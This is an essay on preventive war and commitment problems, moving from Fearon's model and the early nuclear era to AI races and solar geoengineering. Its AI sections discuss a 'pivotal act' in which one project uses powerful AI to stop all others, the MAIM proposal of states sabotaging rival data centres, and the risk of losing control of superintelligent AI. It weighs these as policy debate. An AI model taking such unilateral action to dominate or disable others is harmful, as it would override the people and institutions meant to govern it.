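Because force does so much damage, both sides should prefer a deal. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how rational, well-informed governments could still fail to reach one. Even if it expects no attack, a state that is losing ground may fear the settlement it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, because the rival can't credibly promise to be lenient then.

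Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years. If they go to war, each loses 15 from the fighting, and the winner takes everything in dispute. One state is declining and has an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance next year.

| | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 65 | 5 |
| A 70–30 split that lasts | 70 | 30 |
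| Peace without a binding promise | at most 22 | at least 78 |

Both states prefer the lasting split to war. But next year the declining state could expect only 12 from fighting (30% of 90, minus 15), so its rival will have no reason to give it more than 12. Even if the rival also hands over all of this year's 10, the declining state gets only 22, so it fights now. It would do so for any losses from the war below 70, not just 15.

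Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) showed that whether the rival can compensate the declining state depends on how fast power shifts. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 80% to 78%, the rival could make up the loss out of this year's 10, but it couldn't make up for a fall to 30%.

The theory fits a race for advanced AI better than it fits solar geoengineering, because cooling the planet doesn't make a country strong enough to dictate terms to everyone else. In this simple form, the theory assumes that both sides know how fast power is shifting, but a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to overtake it has the same motive to strike.

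### The American monopoly

In August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and people disagreed about how long that would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would not have one before 1965, if ever. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, notes that many people accepted this forecast. In November 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that it would take the Soviet Union a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

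The US government first tried to reach an agreement. Under its Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy everywhere, with inspectors and penalties, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet government rejected the plan.

Meanwhile, some American officers were considering striking first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea to older theories of air power. Planners expected the next war to be total and knew that no defence could stop every bomber, so destroying the enemy's bombers on the ground seemed logical. General Orvil Anderson went further in an official report on the air war against Japan. He argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force for the eventual destruction of the United States, and that destroying such a force before the enemy can use it is therefore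 defence.

In December 1947, the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini made a similar recommendation. Its chairman was Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its members included several senior officers. The board wanted the country to revise its traditional idea of aggression and prepare to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him, adding that the decision was political and belonged to him. As Gentile says, preventive war never became official policy.

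The monopoly also gave the United States less power to stop anyone than its admirers thought. By Lackey's account, the country had only two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, no air force bomber completed its mission as planned. The Harmon Report, a military study from 1949, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. So by the time the United States had enough bombs to do serious damage, the Soviet Union was about to have its own.

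### Russell's ultimatum

Russell is the most famous civilian associated with preventive war, partly because he had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. What he recommended in the late 1940s is still in dispute. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three policies that critics often run together:

- The West should attack the Soviet Union now or soon.
- The West should go to war unless the Soviet government accepts international control under threat of war, and it will probably accept.
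- The West should make the same threat and keep it, although the Soviet government will probably refuse.

Russell never publicly called for an unconditional attack. In a private letter of September 1945, he wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. The following month he proposed a confederation of countries with a monopoly of force. The Soviet Union would have time to consider joining, and he argued that war would be justified if it refused. He added that a pretext "would not be difficult to find". He repeated versions of this threat in speeches and articles until 1947 and usually said that the Soviet government would probably give way.

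Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan. In March he still supported the threat but would not predict how Moscow would respond. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, that communism must be wiped out and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins considers this the only time Russell recommended the threat while expecting it to fail.

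The press controversy began that November, after Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. In the talk he advised the West to strengthen its alliance until the Russians could see that they would not win a war. When someone then asked about Britain's chances of surviving one, Russell said that if Soviet aggression continued, there could be war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. He made it clear that he preferred the early war. Newspapers reported this as a call to attack, which he denied.

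His later accounts were inconsistent. In 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that he had supported preventive war and did not repent of it, but explained that he had meant pressuring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan. He said he had been prepared to fight, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". At other times he said he had forgotten ever holding the view, or had expressed it only in private.

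Lackey sees little difference between Russell's ultimatum and an outright call for war, because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty, which no great power was likely to do. Perkins replies that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only the right to arm and make war, and that it could have kept its form of government. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, defends Russell more fully, arguing that threatening war to prevent it is a different policy from preventive war, however likely the threat is to succeed. Blitz also treats the letter to Marseille as an outburst during the Berlin blockade rather than a policy.

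A rough calculation suggests that the likelihood matters, at least for someone who judges policies by their results, as Russell usually did. Suppose an early war would do 20 units of harm, a later war between two nuclear powers would do 100, and a successful threat would remove the danger of the later war.

| Policy | Expected harm | Better than waiting if the chance of a later war is above |
|---|---|---|
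| A threat with a 90% chance of success | 2 | 2% |
| A threat with a 20% chance of success | 16 | 16% |
| An immediate attack | 20 | 20% |

On these figures, the policy Russell usually recommended in public was very different from an attack, but the one in the letter to Marseille was close to one. Blitz borrows the philosopher R. M. Hare's point that it can be right to threaten something it would be wrong to do. This point would excuse a bluff, but Russell said he had not been bluffing.

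Lackey's best objection is to Russell's factual assumption that the war would be short and the West would win. Lackey thinks an attack in 1948 would have massacred Russian civilians and then brought the Soviet army into all of continental Western Europe, so an early war might have done nearly as much harm as the later one. Russell didn't know how few atomic bombs there were, because the number was secret, but he could have allowed for his ignorance.

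Threats can also reduce the chance of agreement. In 1947, the American diplomat George Kennan recommended patient containment and warned that tactless threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down even when that was the sensible choice. Blitz regrets that Russell never answered Kennan. Russell did consider a lasting division of the world between the two sides, and in April 1948 he ranked it above every kind of war, but he thought it unlikely. He moved towards war because he underestimated the chance of the peaceful outcome he liked best.

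### Two presidents refuse

The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the atomic bomb and helped found game theory, apparently wanted to attack without an ultimatum. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he supposedly said. *Life* magazine published the remark in 1957, after his death, so it is better evidence of his reputation than of a considered proposal.

The argument for preventive war survived the Soviet test of 1949, which ended the American nuclear monopoly, because the United States still had many more bombs. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Shortly afterwards, Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told an interviewer that, given the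 order, he could destroy Russia's five atomic "nests" in a week. The air force removed him from his post.

TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the arguments for and against a preventive war with the Soviet Union. The case for war was that American superiority would probably never be greater, and that the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the main centres of American industry. The case against was that an air attack might destroy Soviet factories but not the bombs already made and hidden, which the magazine put at between 10 and 60, and that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe while the two countries bombed each other. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1950 at about five, so the magazine overestimated the likely retaliation, but a president could not have safely relied on the lower figure.

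NSC-68, a secret policy paper that Truman's officials wrote in April 1950, had already rejected preventive war. It doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet government surrender. It also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and that a stable order would be hard to build even after a victory. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace.

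His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, was slower to dismiss the idea. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of deterrence became unbearable, the United States might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954 a planning group under the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger.

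Eisenhower decided against preventive war. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what the country would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August he told reporters that a war that left whole cities in ruins could not be called preventive, and that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed one. Later that year he approved a policy that formally rejected preventive war. Rauch, in *Learning From Ike*, regards him as a cold-blooded realist rather than a dove. His question to the officers supports that view, since it was about what a war could achieve.

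Historians disagree about how close preventive war came to being a real option. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that, before 1950, it had been a live issue among a very small minority. Marc Trachtenberg, in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), gave it a much larger place in American thinking between 1949 and 1954, when officials worried about losing their nuclear advantage. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), which discusses a later collection of Trachtenberg's essays, the political scientist Richard Betts praises him for admitting that his research had changed his own mind about how common such motives were. But Betts thinks Trachtenberg makes too little of the difference between preventive and pre-emptive war. That difference affects how to read the evidence, because the Bikini board was mainly worried about a surprise attack, whereas Anderson was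 willing to treat rearmament itself as an attack.

VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006), from *Ethical Realism*, claims that history has refuted the case for preventive war, because the Soviet Union was weaker than it seemed and eventually collapsed on its own. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about a rival, but it doesn't show that the danger was small. If the United States and the Soviet Union had fought a nuclear war in the 1960s, people would probably remember Russell's warnings differently.

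### One project to end all the others

In AI, the most ambitious version of stopping the others is a "pivotal act". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the term for an action that would greatly improve humanity's prospects. In practice it usually means that one project builds powerful AI first and uses it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous version. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), he gave the deliberately crude example of destroying all the world's graphics chips, which he said he would not really recommend. He thought a careful project's restraint would not help for long because, by his estimate, five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could.

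One weakness in the case for joining is that the world has to survive the competitor's AI as well as the careful company's. In the earlier example, this raised the chance of disaster from 15% to 40.5%. If the careful company succeeded, it could avoid the added risk by using a pivotal act to stop its competitor. This would reduce the total danger as long as the act itself carried less risk than the competitor's 30%.

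Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, objects that planning such an act does harm long before anyone can perform it. In "'Pivotal Act' Intentions" (2022), he argues that a project that plans to shut down all the others by force will frighten them and encourage them to race. In the same example, if the competition makes the careful company hurry and raises the risk from its own AI above 40.5%, the plan makes things worse, even if the act itself would have been perfectly safe. Hiding the plan might reduce the fear, but a company with thousands of employees and outside investors would struggle to do so.

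Critch also rejects the assumption that nobody outside the project could be persuaded in time. He argues that a project with AI powerful enough to stop everyone else should be able to show governments and scientists convincing evidence of the danger, and they could then act through legitimate institutions. He later suggested thinking about "pivotal processes", in which many people and organisations together change the course of events.

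This is a strong objection to starting with force, but it depends on how officials react to the evidence. Demonstrating that a system is dangerous also shows how powerful it is, so some governments might respond by regulating such systems and others by trying to get one. Yudkowsky's supporters can also argue that other developers may catch up before persuasion works. Even so, the company would have less reason to use force if it had first tried to convince people, and a government would have a better claim to the authority to stop competitors than a company acting alone.

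### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states make the threat to each other. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

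Their reasoning starts from the same fear as Fearon's. A state that alone had superintelligent AI might be able to dominate the rest, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. If its rivals saw this coming, they would sabotage the project, at first with cyber-attacks and in extreme cases with strikes on data centres. Since each state can foresee the sabotage, none should bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position. To make the standoff more stable, they want states to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

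Like Russell's ultimatum, this is a conditional threat whose supporters hope never to carry it out. The other side would have to concede less, because a state can go on developing AI as long as it doesn't try to get far ahead of everyone else. The threat is also mutual, whereas Russell wanted only the West to make one.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM it has to strike before it has been harmed. It therefore faces the usual forecasting problem of preventive action.

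AI progress may be hard to observe, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025). Satellites can find large data centres, but not better algorithms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is secretly rushing to build superintelligence. An agency detects 80% of such attempts and raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About 30% of its alarms are then real. In the example at the start of this section, stopping the rival did less harm than holding back only if the country was more than 40% sure, so it should not act on one of these alarms alone.

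Even with perfect information, governments might not agree on when to strike. A missile launch happens at a definite moment, but each new AI system may look only slightly more threatening than the last. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but if it strikes early, its rival may see an attack on ordinary economic activity. Supporters of MAIM can reply that an unclear limit also deters, since a leader who doesn't know where the limit is has a reason to stay well back from it. That works only if the leader takes the threat seriously. For example, if winning is worth 100 to a leader and sabotage would leave them 50 worse off than not trying, they will hold back only if they think their rivals are more than two-thirds likely to detect and stop the attempt.

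The threat may also become less effective over time. A state that expects sabotage will protect its data centres, spread them out or hide them. Its rivals would then need more violent methods to do the same damage, and those are more likely to start a war. Many data centres also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so the victim of a limited attack might reasonably think a much larger one had begun. Betts argues elsewhere that preventive war is almost always a bad idea, and a campaign of sabotage could turn into such a war without either side choosing it.

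None of this proves that MAIM is worse than an unrestricted race. Its supporters think that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone names the situation, and that they should agree on some limits beforehand. That is a sound argument for hotlines and clear warnings, but it is less persuasive for relying on the threat of sabotage, because a state could have the hotlines without promising to attack anyone.

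### Giving rivals less reason to strike

The leading state can also influence its rivals' decision about whether to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest consider how it could show restraint to give them less reason to do so.

Fearon's argument suggests that a public promise would achieve little, because a government that intended to dominate everyone would make the same promise. To reassure a rival, the leader has to do something that such a government would refuse to do, or something that would make domination harder later. In the earlier example, the declining state would stop preferring war if it could count on at least 55 of the 90 still to come. A leader could provide some of that assurance by giving others a share in the benefits or control of its AI that it could not easily take back.

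The leader could also slow down. In Powell's analysis, compensation can offset a small shift in power but not a large, sudden one, so a leader that keeps its lead from growing quickly gives rivals less reason to attack. Inspectors could check the pace by monitoring large training runs, though they may also learn technical secrets or find out which facilities would be easiest to sabotage. But tight secrecy has a drawback too, because measures that protect an AI system from theft can look from outside like preparations for a dash.

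All such measures use up some of the leader's advantage. That may be worthwhile if the rival mainly fears domination, but it strengthens a rival that wants to dominate. The leader may not know which kind it faces, so it has reason to begin with steps it can reverse if the other side doesn't respond, although steps that are easier to reverse are also less reassuring.

The Baruch Plan ran into this problem in 1946. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the international authority was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection first and trust the Americans to disarm later. Soviet negotiators wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before they would discuss a full system of control, and the Americans did not trust them to accept such a system afterwards.

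## The case for limiting the damage from outside

A country can prepare for a rival's launch without the rival's consent, so it doesn't need the kind of trust that was missing in 1946. It can build defences, help write rules before anyone has a programme to protect, and study the technology in public so that whoever uses it first makes fewer mistakes. These measures do less harm than launching first or attacking an airfield, so a government can justify them on weaker evidence.

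In the earlier cooling example, a reckless programme does 10 units of harm, a careful one does 2 and no programme does none. Suppose that monitoring, rainfall forecasts and drought aid would cut the harm from a reckless programme to 6, and would cost 0.2 units whether or not anyone launched. If q is the chance that the hasty country goes ahead, the careful country has these choices:

| The careful country | Expected harm | Best choice if q is |
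|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10q | below 5% |
| Prepares from outside | 0.2 + 6q | between 5% and 30% |
| Launches first | 2 | above 30% |

If preparing were impossible, launching first would be the best choice whenever the chance of a reckless launch was above 20%. Preparation raises that threshold to 30% because it leaves less harm for a careful launch to prevent. But a country that is nearly certain of a reckless launch can't rely on preparation alone, since with these numbers more than half of the harm would still occur.

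### Getting the defences ready first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom called the general approach "differential technological development". He thought that some developers would probably evade a ban on a commercially attractive technology, but that people could still influence which inventions came first. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests to advance quickly and biological weapons to advance as slowly as possible. He also accepted a pre-emptive strike on a country that refused to regulate an extremely dangerous technology, to delay the danger until defences were ready.

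Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and funders. (They renamed it in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).) They recommend advancing three kinds of technology ahead of a dangerous one:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. A reflective particle that did not damage the ozone layer would be one.
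- Defensive technologies leave it as it is and protect people from its effects, as crops that survive a weak monsoon would.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger. Cheap clean energy, for instance, reduces the demand for artificial cooling.

Clean energy is also their main evidence that the approach can work. *Differential Technology Development*, which Anders Sandberg co-authored, reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would cut the price by almost 90%. Early buyers paid too much for their electricity, but their purchases made solar panels cheap for later buyers.

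Sandberg expects the approach to work best when the protective technology acts directly on the harm, improves on something that already exists, and is cheap enough to spread. Another advantage is that a single funder can pay for a vaccine even if all the others think it a waste of money, whereas a ban needs nearly everyone to comply. The approach fails if nobody can tell which technologies are protective, and people have misjudged what a technology would do before. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber.

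Even defences that people can identify may not stay ahead of the danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a hopeful model in which large organisations develop defences while small groups, who might misuse science, are some years behind. Suppose the delay is ten years. If science grows by 2% a year, the small groups have 82% of the large organisations' capabilities. If it grows by 5%, they have only 61%, so faster science increases the defenders' advantage. But if AI gave the small groups half of the capabilities they lacked, those figures would rise to 91% and 81%. The result also depends on the more advanced side being the responsible one, so it is not very reassuring about solar geoengineering, where the reckless actor may well be a great power.

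A lead in science does not guarantee a remedy either. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very good AI system for predicting how proteins behave might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of relying on defence against advanced AI, because the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. For example, with five independent threats and a 90% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all five would be only 59%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that building AI for defence may also speed up attacks. The approach is therefore most promising for a narrow danger with a direct remedy.

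### Why stopping is dangerous

Solar geoengineering imitates the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it sent more than ten million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where the gas formed sulphuric acid droplets that reflected sunlight. According to Infostart's *Klímavédelem* (2026), the average global temperature fell by a little over half a degree Celsius.

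The cooling from an eruption lasts only a year or two, because the droplets fall out of the stratosphere. A cooling programme would therefore have to keep replacing them, while much of the carbon dioxide they offset would stay in the air for centuries. Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.2°C a decade and the droplets hide all of that warming for fifty years. If the flights then stop, most of the hidden 1°C could arrive within a decade or two, several times as fast as without the programme. This rapid warming, known as termination shock, would give farmers and ecosystems much less time to adjust. In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner notes that stopping might be worse than never having started, so a programme could in effect become permanent.

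Outsiders could reduce this danger. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that if a few powerful countries agreed on the programme and kept spare aircraft, it could survive all but the most extreme disasters. If war or bankruptcy grounded one country's fleet, another could take over. But a country with spare aircraft could also start its own programme, so protecting the existing one this way is close to joining it.

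### Arming the future

The argument for early research became prominent in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate, called for serious study of stratospheric cooling. He still thought cutting emissions was by far the better policy, but he considered it a "pious wish" to expect enough cuts. Gardiner sets out the reasoning in nine steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change, but countries have made little progress and probably won't make much more soon.
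2. If they don't, people may later have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad.
4. People will be able to choose it only if scientists start serious research now.

A similar argument applies to a desperate or reckless government that may launch a programme no matter what anyone says. It might learn from public research which doses and latitudes would disrupt rainfall least. The same research could help its neighbours work out whether the programme had caused a drought and, if so, claim compensation.

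Gardiner's first objection is that preparing may help cause the emergency. Politicians may cut emissions less if they think scientists are working on a way out. Big projects also tend to get finished once started, because people want to justify the money they have spent and new institutes promote their own field. And even if scientists agree not to use the results they publish, a rogue government can still use them.

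Gardiner also thinks the argument considers too few options. A generation worried about its grandchildren could fund a huge effort to make clean energy cheap, store solar panels for an emergency, or set up a programme for climate refugees. Crutzen's supporters might answer that none of this is politically realistic. Gardiner asks why people with so little faith in politics expect it to deliver modest, careful research.

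His most original objection concerns responsibility. The "we" who may one day have to choose geoengineering includes both the people who caused the emergency and the people who will have to live through it. If I put you in serious danger through my own fault, I owe you more than a bad way out. Rich countries might owe the victims an enormous compensation fund, or even have to try risky geoengineering on themselves to prevent a later catastrophe. They would be even more to blame if they had cut emissions less because they knew others could fall back on geoengineering.

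Gardiner uses William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* to illustrate what the victims might suffer. In the novel, the Nazis force a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Even if she chooses as well as anyone could, the choice ruins her life. Gardiner suggests that forcing people into such a choice is a serious wrong in itself, whichever option they take. A government that used geoengineering to prevent a worse disaster might kill people who would otherwise have survived, and its members would have to live with those deaths.

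### What researchers can reply

Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, reconstructs the argument's assumptions to find out which objections undermine it. This is useful because some of Gardiner's objections undermine it much more than others. The objection that rich countries owe compensation as well as research, for example, does not weaken the case for research. Gardiner concludes only that the case is far from straightforward, and he never claims to have shown that all research should stop.

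The objection that preparing makes use more likely challenges the central argument, and its force depends on the numbers. In the example at the start of this section, suppose there is a 20% chance of a reckless launch if nobody prepares. Preparing would reduce the expected harm from 2 units to 1.4 if that chance stayed the same, but it would do more harm than good if it raised the chance above 30%. If preparing also weakened emission cuts enough to do 0.3 units of harm, that threshold would fall to 25%.

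In 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues reported some evidence on emission cuts from an experiment in Germany in which people could buy carbon offsets with real money. Those who had learned about stratospheric cooling did not buy fewer offsets, and if anything they bought more, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. This counts against the simplest version of Gardiner's worry, but the result may not apply to oil companies or finance ministers, who have more to gain from delay than people spending a small sum in an experiment.

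Researchers can also point out that much useful preparation doesn't teach anyone how to launch. A satellite that tracks particles and a fund for drought victims help whether or not the hasty government has read any research on aircraft design. But even these measures could encourage a launch if the government expects other countries to pay for the damage.

In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, Gardiner (2013) rejects two versions of the claim that desperate nations would be justified in using geoengineering and that developed countries ought to help them by doing research. But outsiders can limit the damage even if the desperate nation isn't justified, just as a nurse can hand out clean needles without approving of heroin. Gardiner cites the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who compared geoengineering to giving an addict methadone instead of weaning him off drugs. Doctors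 prescribe methadone because it prevents deaths, so the comparison is a weaker objection to geoengineering than it sounds.

### Harvard's balloon and the start-ups

Harvard researchers planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which could have been a model of open research. A balloon about 20 km up would have released at most around two kilograms of chalk-like powder and measured how it behaved. Pinatubo released roughly ten billion times that mass of sulphur dioxide, so the experiment could not have affected the climate. People objected to what it might lead to. In 2021, the Swedish Space Corporation called off a flight that would only have tested the equipment, after protests from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having released any powder.

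SCoPEx's opponents could take this as proof that people can stop a programme before it gains momentum, but the people they stopped were willing to ask permission, and less careful people had already started. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide from weather balloons in Mexico without asking the government, and it now sells "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. Hendrik's *Un startup israeliano-american spune că a creat o particulă capabilă să „diminueze” lumina solară* (2026) recounts that Mexico responded with a ban in 2023. The company moved its launches to the United States, and Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) still described it as releasing the gas in September 2026. Its balloons are much too small to cool the planet.

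Stardust Solutions is a more serious venture, which former Israeli government physicists helped found in 2023. It has raised $75 million to develop a reflective particle and the equipment to spread and track it. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the company wants governments as customers. According to Infostart, the company has no plans to deploy the particle itself and says it wants to give governments the tools and data to decide. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told *The Atlantic* that he hopes governments will agree on international rules within a few years, as they did for chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

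Stardust has been less open than this suggests. Hendrik reports that in the spring of 2026 the company published principles and a 14-page framework without revealing what the particle was made of, though Yedvab promised details in the following months. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations complained that nobody knew what the company intended to put into the stratosphere. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported plans for outdoor experiments as early as April and quoted Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell University, who worried that the company was moving much too fast.

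Gardiner's point about momentum applies well to Stardust, whose investors will probably make money only if some government decides to buy. Supporters of public research can reply that the work falls to companies like this when universities withdraw. The timing doesn't show whether they are right, because the founders started Stardust after the Swedish flight fell through but before Harvard gave up, and we don't know whether a successful SCoPEx would have discouraged them or helped them raise money. There is a public alternative in the UK, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million in 2025 for research on climate cooling, including a few small outdoor experiments.

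### Writing the rules early

In January 2022, the political scientist Frank Biermann and other scholars proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would ban outdoor experiments, refuse to fund the technology's development or grant patents for it, and never deploy it, even if somebody else had developed it. They would also oppose making it a policy option in international bodies. Ordinary climate research could continue. More than sixty scientists replied the following year with an open letter calling for more research on reflecting sunlight.

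The agreement would do little to restrain a determined great power that refused to sign. But it could hurt Stardust, because each signatory would be one fewer customer. It would also prevent small outdoor tests that might reveal a particle's dangers, so the countries that signed might know less about a reckless launch when it came.

Early bans have sometimes worked. Sandberg cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which the parties to a UN weapons convention adopted in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. He finds that bans tend to succeed if the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology, and a single authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. A fleet of special aircraft easily meets the first condition. Few governments want to use one today, but that could change after a few terrible summers, which is a reason to negotiate early. The third condition is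 not met, because no single authority exists. Sandberg warns that none of the bans he reviewed was watertight.

The rules are currently weak. IO+ describes a de facto moratorium on large-scale use under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which leaves it unclear whether small commercial experiments are allowed. The non-use agreement is still a proposal, though in August 2023 the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment called for a global non-use mechanism for solar geoengineering.

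Meanwhile the field is growing. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported in November that researchers, advocates and funders had met in private to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Scientists often have good reasons to talk privately, but the case for early research as damage control depends on whether outsiders can see and use the results. If rogue players are as unlikely to take over as the Salata Institute reported, research is less useful for protecting against a small, desperate country than for helping other countries check a great power's claims about its own programme.

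### Giving defenders a head start

Defence-first release is a quicker version of the same idea that AI companies can use for systems that are good at hacking. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal break in or help the owner repair it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes a common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, unlike on land, where the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. If defenders get the model first, they can repair some of the flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

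OpenAI did something like this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and said it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak. The plan depends on defenders repairing the most important systems before other developers match those abilities or thieves steal the model.

After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and everyone who uses the program has to install it. Suppose the first fixes take two months, and every three months after that, half of the systems that are still vulnerable install them.

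| Others catch up after | Systems still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 63% |
| 8 months | 25% |
| 14 months | 6% |

In practice, some systems are never repaired. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades, because it has to run without interruption or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. If a tenth of the systems were never repaired, about 16% would still be vulnerable after 14 months. Publishing a fix can also put users who are slow to install it in more danger, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

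A developer that stays ahead can keep giving defenders a better model than attackers have. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that this advantage disappears as performance in a field approaches its limit, because the best model is hardly better than the others. Safety then depends on whether the ability itself favours attackers or defenders.

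## Whether the others would have gone ahead

Joining a race, sabotaging a rival and preparing defences all have drawbacks, and governments accept them mainly because they believe someone else is about to go ahead. American leaders believed this wrongly about a German atomic bomb in 1942 and correctly about a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1950. But the scientists who feared a German bomb weren't foolish, and perhaps the United States should still have waited before building the hydrogen bomb.

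### The German bomb

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, feared that German scientists would turn the discovery into a weapon. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote a letter, which Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that a single uranium bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port.

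They had little evidence about Germany. Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He linked this to the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a senior official's son, who worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. The evidence was consistent with a bomb project, but also with ordinary curiosity about an exciting discovery.

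They also asked for fairly little. According to the Library of Congress (2020), they wanted the government to secure good uranium ore, appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, and help pay for research. The letter reached Roosevelt in October 1939, after the war had begun. He did not approve a serious atomic programme until October 1941, and the Americans moved from research to production in 1942.

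By then, according to the Nuclear Museum, many physicists thought that Germany might be two years ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German programme and was assuming that German physicists were as capable as his own. His warning also supported his case for a larger American effort.

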